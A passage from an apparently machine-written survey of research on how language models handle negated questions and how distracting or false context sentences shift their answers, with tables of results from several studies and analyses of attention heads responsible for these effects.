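Zhou and colleagues suspected that the models process "not" in their middle layers, and that later layers then make the associated word more likely again. They switched off attention, the part of each layer that lets one position draw information from others, so that the position being processed could draw only on itself and on the marker that begins the text. They did this from a chosen layer to the end of the network, and tried each layer as the starting point.

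The last column of the table shows the best result for each model. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 points, and the best starting layer was always in the second half of the network. By that layer, accuracy on positive prompts had nearly reached its normal level. The researchers picked the best layer using the same prompts they report scores on, so the gains are probably slightly too high. Removing information from a model still improved its answers. About a third of the answers remained wrong, so late attention explains only part of the problem.

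Zhou and colleagues also examined what the middle layers contribute. They translated the output of these layers into the words it makes more probable and found "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". For more than 80% of the prompts, another language model judged that at least one such word fit the negated phrase. For more than 30%, it judged that the layers made words related to the original phrase less probable. The test was lenient because one match among the top ten words from each of nine layers was enough. But the test for suppressed words was similar, so the difference between 80% and 30% is some evidence that these models process negation mainly by making alternatives more probable.

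### Negating questions that a model can answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues report the largest recent test in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026). They took questions from six existing collections and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", so that "What is the capital of India?" became "What is not the capital of India?" After removing flawed items, they had 105,048 pairs and used about half for the final test. They tested six open-weight models and two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

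Yoon and colleagues counted a negated question only if the model had answered the plain version correctly. The answer change rate is the share of these cases in which the model gave a different answer after negation. Unlike the negated error rate, it doesn't favor models that recall few facts. Subtracting it from 100% gives the share of answers that stayed the same, which for BERT-large on T-REx could only be estimated, at roughly 80%.

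| Model | Plain questions correct | Answer changed, all sources | Answer changed, PopQA | Answer changed, RippleEdits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 40.8% | 14.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 58.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 68.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 55.4% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 43.3% | 13.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 56.2% | 32.0% |
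| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 66.3% | 51.0% |

(The figures for all sources are averages over six collections, or four for Llama and OLMo, which can't process images.)

PopQA consists of short factual questions, while RippleEdits consists of unfinished sentences such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", a format closer to LAMA's. All eight models changed their answers less often on RippleEdits. Llama 3.1 repeated its correct answer in 86.5% of RippleEdits cases, about as bad as BERT-large, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 49%. The two datasets cover different facts, so the format may not be the only reason for the gap.

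When the models changed their answers, 87% to 98% of the new answers were of the right type, such as another city. BERT-large's answers for what the capital of Azerbaijan is not, "included" and "mentioned", would have failed this check. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the answers even though it was one of the models tested. But on a sample of Gemma 3 12B's answers, its decisions about whether an answer was a repeat matched the majority of three human judges 98% of the time.

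The six open-weight models were more likely to repeat an answer on the negated prompt when they had been more confident in it on the plain one. This fits the suggestion by Kletz and colleagues that a stored fact can outweigh "not", but it is equally consistent with a strong word association.

### Larger models and better recall

The three Gemma models differ mainly in size, and the larger ones changed their answers more often, at rates of 39.1%, 47.4% and 62.6% from smallest to largest. Jang and colleagues and Truong and colleagues found the opposite trend, partly because they counted differently. Multiplying each Gemma model's accuracy by its repeat rate gives a rough share of all questions that it first answered correctly and then answered the same way again. In the same order, these shares are about 20%, 22% and 17%.

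The older way of counting would therefore make the middle model look worse than the smallest, even though it repeated a smaller share of its correct answers. Better recall can thus raise the error rate even as models get better at negation. Showing that this happened in the earlier studies would require rescoring them on only the questions that each model had answered correctly. Size alone also doesn't determine how well models from different families handle negation, since Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters changed its answers more often than GPT-5.6 Luna did.

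### Facts that come with the question

Two of the collections, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds, pair questions about invented people and places with documents that contain the information needed to answer them. One question is who Vita Herrera's father-in-law is. A model can't have stored the answer in training, and no association from its training text would lead to it.

Averaged over the eight models, the answer change rate was 56% on PhantomWiki and 34% on SynthWorlds, where the facts came with the question. It was 55% on PopQA and 35% on RippleEdits, which test facts learned in training. So the models repeated their answers about as often whether they were given the facts or had to recall them. The close match could be partly luck, because the questions differ in difficulty and wording, and seeing a name in the documents may encourage a model to repeat it.

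Still, this is the study's most useful result for interpreting negated LAMA. A model that correctly names Vita Herrera's father-in-law has found the fact in the documents. If it then gives the same name when asked who is *not* her father-in-law, it has the fact but fails to apply "not", which is the failure the negation reading attributes to BERT. This doesn't show that BERT stored the fact about Havana, but it does show that repeating an answer after "not" is poor evidence that a model lacks the fact.

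### Suppressing one answer and promoting another

Yoon and colleagues traced what happens inside four of the open-weight models and propose that "not" has three effects. It weakens some attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention) that normally use "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid". Other heads strengthen information about the type of answer, here a city. Individual neurons then promote a particular answer of that type, such as "Paris", and they tend to promote the same one whichever answer the model has to avoid. The model therefore makes "Madrid" less likely and something else more likely, without using "Madrid" to work out what to exclude. It repeats "Madrid" if the change is too small. It can also fail if the promoted answer is the one it should avoid, as "Paris" would be for the capital of France.

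There is good evidence that these parts of the network affect the answer. In Gemma 3 12B, one of the retrieving heads gave 36% of its attention to words like "Spain" in the plain question. That share fell to 9% when the model successfully changed its answer, but only to 17% when it repeated its answer. In a set of cases where the model had failed by repeating its answer, doubling the change that negation caused in 256 selected neurons reduced repeats from 100% to 59%. The other three models responded similarly.

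The explanation of the failures is less certain. If the model repeats "Madrid" because it retrieves it too strongly, the retrieving heads should support the original answer more in failed cases than in successful ones. Yoon and colleagues found no such difference in any of the four models. Their evidence about favorites also has a weakness because they identified each model's favorite from the same test answers, including repeated ones. An answer that a model often repeats is therefore more likely to qualify as a favorite.

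Zhou and colleagues found that a model's alternative answer depends on what "not" excludes, as with "solid" for "not gas", whereas Yoon and colleagues found that models favor certain alternatives mostly regardless of what is excluded. The tasks may explain the difference, since "not gas" leaves only a few states of matter, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world and gives no reason to prefer one. The two groups also explain failures differently, though both explanations could be true of the same model. Zhou and colleagues blame late attention that works against the correction, and Yoon and colleagues think the correction itself is often too weak.

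### Training for a larger correction

Yoon and colleagues tried to fix the problem by exaggerating the change that negation already causes. Let $z$ be the scores that the original model gives to all possible first tokens of its answer. The training target for a negated question is

$$z_{\text{target}} = z_{\text{plain}} + \beta\,(z_{\text{negated}} - z_{\text{plain}})$$

With $\beta = 1$, the target matches the model's existing behavior. The method raises $\beta$ until another token leads the original answer by the same margin that the original answer had over the second-ranked token on the plain question, so a more confident answer needs a larger correction.

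Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the plain question, a lead of 4. Adding "not" lowers "Madrid" by 2 to 8 and raises "Paris" by 1 to 7, so "Madrid" still scores higher. Multiplying these changes by a $\beta$ of about 2.7 gives scores of 4.7 and 8.7, so "Paris" leads by 4. The model is then trained to match these new scores, with a penalty for changing its answers to plain questions.

They trained Gemma 3 12B this way on 14,951 pairs from PopQA and compared it with other methods, including unlikelihood training, which Hosseini and colleagues had used on BERT.

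| Training | Answer changed, PopQA | New answer of right type, PopQA | Variety of answers, PopQA | Answer changed, other five sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 46.9% |
| Exaggerated correction | 96.6% | 99.9% | 86.5% | 85.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 54.0% | 75.2% | 89.4% |
| Examples of other answers | 96.8% | 100% | 8.0% | 86.5% |

Variety is 100% minus the most common answer's share of all answers, computed within each answer type. The table shows why a low repeat rate isn't enough. Unlikelihood training nearly eliminated repeats, but almost half of the new answers on PopQA were of the wrong type. Training on examples of other answers mostly taught the model to give the same reply every time. The exaggerated correction avoided both problems and barely affected accuracy on plain questions or on four general tests.

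Yoon and colleagues also report change rates after their training for two groups of questions, split by whether the right answer was the model's top prediction. These rates, 40.2% and 67.1%, can't describe the same results as the overall rates of 85.0% and 96.6% in the table, because an overall rate has to lie between the rates of its two groups.

### Odd questions, reasoning and untested models

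Few people would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", and the question doesn't suggest any of the relevant alternatives that Asher and Bhar expect negation to bring to mind. A model trained to be helpful might reasonably treat the "not" as a typing error and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical, had one clear meaning and negated the whole original statement. They didn't require the questions to sound natural, and they told the judge to accept grammatical ones that would be unusual in conversation. They also didn't have people answer the questions, so nobody knows how often a person in a hurry would say "Madrid".

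The oddness of the negated sentences probably explains some of the repeated answers, but the problem also appears in ordinary English, such as instructions not to do something. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation. In the benchmark's own results, accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same content was negated with a prefix, such as "un-", or with "not".

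A model that can reason in writing before it answers might easily avoid the error. It could note that Madrid is the capital, that the question asks for something else, and that any other city will do. Yoon and colleagues don't say whether GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5 could reason before answering, and their appendix on the evaluation doesn't make this clear. If both models had to answer immediately, the results are weak evidence of how they perform in normal use with reasoning switched on. A repeat rate of 40% to 52% would be much more surprising if they did reason first. Running the same questions with and without reasoning would show whether it prevents the error.

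The study also omits the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and there seems to be no comparable test of them yet. The improvement from the smallest Gemma to the largest gives some reason to expect that these stronger models would repeat themselves less often, but GPT-5.6 Luna's 48.0% shows that a model can recall more facts than a smaller one and still be worse at leaving them out.

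## Distracting words in later, larger models

No published study seems to have run misprimed LAMA on any model newer than those Kassner and Schütze tested. The closest is a short experiment on models of GPT-3's generation in *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023), which turned negated LAMA questions into a choice between two answers. On a sample of 100 questions, accuracy fell from 54% for the smallest GPT-3 to 33% for the largest, where guessing would give 50%. Putting a word in front of the question, as in "Apple? iPhone is not made by", made accuracy fall more steeply with size. But "Apple" is both the misprime and the answer to the question without "not", so the experiment can't distinguish a model that copies the first word from one that ignores "not".

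### One word before the question

*Llama See, Llama Do* is a better guide to the effect of a single word. Jingcheng Niu and colleagues used 15 of the 47 relations in LRE, a collection of more than 10,000 facts and common-sense associations. They tested five left-to-right models: GPT-2 XL, three ordinary Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and one instruction-trained Llama model.

Each question appeared alone and then with one of four kinds of context before it. For "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the related context was a true sentence about another fruit ("On the inside, bananas are white"), and the irrelevant context was a true sentence about something else ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa"). The random context was a single word, such as "Promotion". The counterfactual context was a false sentence about the other fruit ("On the inside, bananas are green").

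One of the study's printed examples is almost a misprime. Llama-3.1-8B confidently gives the right answer to "Greece is located on the continent of", but putting "Asia." in front pulls its prediction toward "Asia". Like the 2020 input "Prussia? Munich is located in [MASK]", this puts a wrong answer of a suitable kind on its own before an ordinary statement. However, the Greek example is only an illustration. In the main experiment, the single words were random, and suitable wrong answers appeared only inside whole sentences. The study therefore has no counterpart to the hardest misprimes, which put a wrong answer that BERT-large already favored directly before the question.

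All five models gave a word a higher probability once it had appeared in the input, even if the word was random. *Llama See, Llama Do* named this effect contextual entrainment. Researchers already knew that language models copy sequences, so that after "A B", a second "A" makes "B" more likely. Entrainment doesn't need the start of a sequence to be repeated. This is clearest with the single random words, because the related sentences often share wording with the question and could trigger both kinds of copying.

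### A higher probability is not a changed answer

The table gives average probabilities before and after a random word.

| Model | Right answer, no context | Right answer, after random word | Random word, no context | Random word, after it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 18% | 16% | 0.02% | 0.23% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 32% | 0.04% | 0.55% |
| Llama-2-13B | 32% | 26% | 0.04% | 0.97% |
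| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 34% | 0.03% | 0.35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | 27% | 24% | 0.004% | 0.36% |

The random word became 10 to 100 times as probable, but its probability started so low that it still averaged less than 1%. The right answer lost 2 to 8 percentage points on average. The top answer may still have changed on some questions, but the paper doesn't count them.

It does give answer ranks for one relation, countries' capitals. Adding a distracting sentence before the question raised the wrong capital from an average rank of about 1,757 to 38 in Llama-3.1-8B's predictions. The right capital had an average rank of 1.00 with and without the distraction, so the top answer practically never changed. Capitals are an easy case, though, and were also among the questions on which BERT-large was hardest to mislead.

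When the question asked which continent a landmark is on, a true sentence about another landmark lowered the probability of the right answer from 36% to 28% on average and raised that of the wrong continent from 0.9% to about 7%, so some top answers probably changed. The drop in the right answer's probability was the largest for any relation with related context, so "Asia" and Greece may be an unusually favorable example of distraction.

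False sentences influenced the models' predictions more than true ones. When asked about Greece, the models favored "Africa" after "Japan is in Africa" more strongly than they favored "Asia" after "Japan is in Asia". In another example, the researchers put "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" before a question about the capital of Nigeria. "Abuja" still ranked first and was about 2.4 times as probable as "Berlin", which ranked second. "Moscow" ranked fourth. Copying can't be the whole explanation because "Berlin" wasn't in the input. The model presumably supplied the real capital of Germany itself.

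### Why a distracting sentence can help

Related sentences made the right answer more probable on average in all five models, for example from 39% to 47% in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers attribute this to the sentence clarifying the question. Llama-3.1-8B's top completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". Putting "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" before the prompt shifted them to "Spanish" and related words. The ten examples that Cao and colleagues put before each question helped BERT-large in a similar way.

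The added sentence may not need to be relevant, however. On the questions about languages, an unrelated true sentence raised the right answer from 23% to 56%, as much as a related one did. A random word lowered it to 18%. Perhaps any plain factual sentence leads the model to complete the text as if it came from something like an encyclopedia.

The instruction-trained Llama was the only model for which irrelevant sentences raised the right answer's score on average over all relations. They raised its probability from 27% to 34%. Random words lowered it to 24% and became about 100 times as probable themselves, the largest increase of the five, so instruction training didn't remove entrainment. The model may have gained more from seeing what an ordinary factual statement looks like.

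### Larger models copy more but recall better

Niu's group saw no difference between smaller and larger models, but five models from several generations can't reveal much of a trend. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, used two families whose members differ mainly in size, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. They measured a word's pull as the change in its score (the $z$ that the model converts into a probability) when the context is added. They then fitted a curve

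$$E(N) = a \cdot N^{b}$$

where $E$ is the pull, $N$ the number of parameters, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. For Cerebras-GPT, $b$ was 0.217 for random words and −0.330 for false statements. Doubling a model's size would therefore strengthen the pull of a random word by about 16% and weaken that of a false statement by about 20%.

The next table also gives the right answer's lead, which is its score minus the distracting word's score. A lead of 1 means the right answer is about 2.7 times as probable as the distracting word, and a lead of 5 means it is about 150 times as probable. A negative lead means the distracting word is more probable.

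| Cerebras-GPT | Random word: pull | Right answer's lead | Related true sentence: pull | Right answer's lead | False statement: pull | Right answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 million | 0.82 | 5.54 | 7.06 | −4.09 | 9.69 | −5.53 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.28 | 8.24 | 5.20 | 1.00 | 4.54 | −0.27 |
| 13 billion | 1.97 | 8.24 | 3.90 | 4.37 | 2.30 | 1.03 |

Kukreja and colleagues describe the largest models as "twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens" as the smallest. This is true of how strongly a random word pulls a model toward repeating it, but it doesn't mean the word is more likely to make a large model answer incorrectly. The biggest model also recalls facts better, so the right answer's lead over the random word is larger than in the smallest model. From 1.3 billion parameters on, the stronger pull and better recall roughly cancel out.

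False statements are a more serious problem for small models. After "The capital of Germany is Munich", "Munich" competes with "Berlin" as the answer to the very question that follows. In the smallest Cerebras-GPT, the false word was typically about 250 times as probable as the right one, and only the largest of the seven models favored the right answer on average. Pythia did better, with a positive average lead at every size and for every kind of context. (In *Llama See, Llama Do*, the false statements were about a different subject, so the two studies' results for them aren't directly comparable.)

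These are old models with no instruction training. None is a masked model, and Kukreja and colleagues caution that BERT may behave differently. An average lead also can't show how many individual answers changed.

### Whole sentences and wrong answers

Changed answers are easier to see in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026), which had six models answer LRE questions freely and checked whether each reply contained the right answer. The sentences placed before the questions were either true and about another subject ("Paris is part of France" before "Which country is Tokyo in?") or false and about the same subject ("Tokyo is part of France").

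| Model | No context | After true sentence | After false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-trained | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-trained | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

After a true sentence, the ordinary Llama lost at least 44% of its right answers, close to the half that BERT-large lost after a misprime of the right kind. The instruction-trained version lost at least 8%. Both figures are minimums because some wrong answers may have become right. A true but irrelevant sentence therefore seldom misled the instruction-trained models, but they still lost 12 to 24 points after a false sentence about the same subject. Some of that second loss may occur because the model relies on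 the sentence it was given, which isn't always a fault.

The result for the ordinary Llama seems to contradict *Llama See, Llama Do*, where related sentences made the right answer more probable in the same model. The format probably explains much of the difference. In that paper, the context and the question were usually both statements, so the context served as an example for the question. Here, a statement comes before a question, and a model trained only to continue text may not continue with an answer. Gemma's drop to 7.6% after a true sentence, far below its score after a false one, also looks more like a formatting problem than an effect of misinformation.

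A control that put the model's own earlier answer before the question supports this suspicion. The instruction-trained Gemma's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 53.2%, even though most of those earlier answers were right. The other five models' accuracy changed by 4 points or less. As in the 2020 experiment, part of the drop in accuracy can come from having any text before the question.

For the study's main measurement, Liu and Chu calculated how much more probable the words of the whole sentence became, on average, in the model's reply once the sentence had appeared in the input. In tests of 26 models with up to 72 billion parameters, the probability rose whether the sentence was true or false. For sentences expressing an opinion, the increase was smaller in larger models of newer families too. In Qwen3, each word became about 50 times as probable at 0.6 billion parameters and about 28 times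 as probable at 32 billion (3.91 and 3.35 on a logarithmic scale). The increase for true factual sentences also shrank with model size.

For false factual sentences, however, the increase grew slightly with model size. This appears to conflict with the results for Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, where false statements had less influence on larger models. But most of the words in "Tokyo is part of France" would also appear in a correct reply, so an average over the whole sentence is a poor measure of the one word that makes it false.

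### Longer distractions and newer models

Researchers studied distraction in longer tasks before the term "entrainment" was introduced. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues found that irrelevant text in school arithmetic problems led models to wrong solutions, according to *ENTRAP-VL* (Goyal, Das and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues have prepared 1,500 items for testing entrainment in models that process both images and text, but they haven't yet published results for any model.

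*Wrong and More Confident*, a July 2026 study, tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam and reports that an irrelevant passage lowered their accuracy. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as the others, which is some evidence that reasoning doesn't solve the problem. But a whole passage in an economics task can mislead a model in ways that "Asia." cannot, since the model might try to use the passage in its calculation.

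It is also unclear whether instruction training generally protects models from distracting words. It helped all three families in Liu and Chu's factual test, but *Memory vs. Context?* found that training after the initial text-prediction stage changes how much models rely on memorized answers rather than the input, and that this effect is inconsistent across families. Even unrelated prose could change how much a model relied on what it had memorized. The tests with a single random word covered models with up to 13 billion parameters, so it is unknown how the strongest models of late 2026 would respond to one.

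### Switching off the heads

Niu's group also looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that cause entrainment. The researchers gave each of the model's 1,024 attention heads a switch that sets its output to zero, and used gradient descent, the method that also trains the model itself, to find the best combination of switches. The search minimized

$$L = z_{\text{distractor}} - z_{\text{right}} + \lambda s$$

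where the first two terms are the scores of the distracting and the right word, $s$ is roughly the share of heads switched off, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that share counts. The model's own parameters stayed the same. The researchers then tested the chosen heads on facts that the search hadn't used.

The search found 36 of these "entrainment heads" for capitals and 30 to 110 for other relations (about 3% to 11% of all heads). Switching them off moved the distracting capital from an average rank of 38 back to about 1,290. In the example about Nigeria, "Berlin" and "Moscow" fell to 53rd and 68th place.

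Exactly which heads are responsible is less certain. Five repeat searches for capitals each selected between 60 and 96 heads, and any two searches shared 32% to 55% of the heads that either selected. This overlap is far greater than chance but leaves open many alternative sets of heads. The researchers concluded that the heads are specific to a relation, since each relation produced a different set. Zheng and Shi (2026) revise this conclusion in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They searched 19 relations together and found 80 heads that worked slightly better on average than sets found for each relation separately. Of these 80, 75 also appeared in at least one of the separate searches.

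Switching off the heads does more than cancel the distraction. For capitals, the right answer's lead over the distracting word was 10.76 without a distraction and 7.69 with one. With the heads off, it rose to 13.20 despite the distraction. Zheng and Shi saw the same overshoot when switching off their shared heads, which recovered an average of 146% of the lost lead. This is unsurprising, because both searches selected heads for any increase in the lead, whether or not it came from undoing the distraction.

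The side effects are also hard to judge. Averaged over the 15 relations, Llama-3.1-8B's top answer was right 55% of the time with the heads for capitals turned off, compared with 56% before. But accuracy fell from 72.0% to 54.5% on which country a landmark is in, and rose from 37.0% to 60.3% on languages. The researchers consider the top answer too unstable a measure and prefer to count how often the right answer is among the top three or top ten. However, their top-three and top-ten figures with the heads off are identical for all 15 relations, which suggests a copying error.

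"Abuja" and the other capitals kept first place throughout, so these results don't show that a lost answer can be recovered. Liu and Chu provide that evidence by switching off the 2% to 4% of heads that at least half of their 16 relation-specific searches had selected. In the instruction-trained Llama, a true but irrelevant sentence had lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 77.7%. Switching off the shared heads raised it to 82.2%, while switching off the same number of random heads lowered it further, to 75.5%. The ordinary Gemma recovered much less. The added sentence had lowered its accuracy from 61.5% to 7.8%, and switching off the shared heads raised it only to 9.3%.

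Setting a head to zero can't give a model the fact that Tokyo is in Japan, so if the right answer returns, the rest of the network must already have been able to supply it, and the distraction had only outweighed it. For the instruction-trained Llama, this is good evidence for the competition reading of such errors. It doesn't show that the model recalled a fact, because a guess based on a Japanese-sounding name could return in the same way, and these studies didn't remove questions with such clues. There doesn't seem to have been a comparable search for entrainment heads in BERT, so whether "Moscow" would return to first place after "Kiev?" remains untested.
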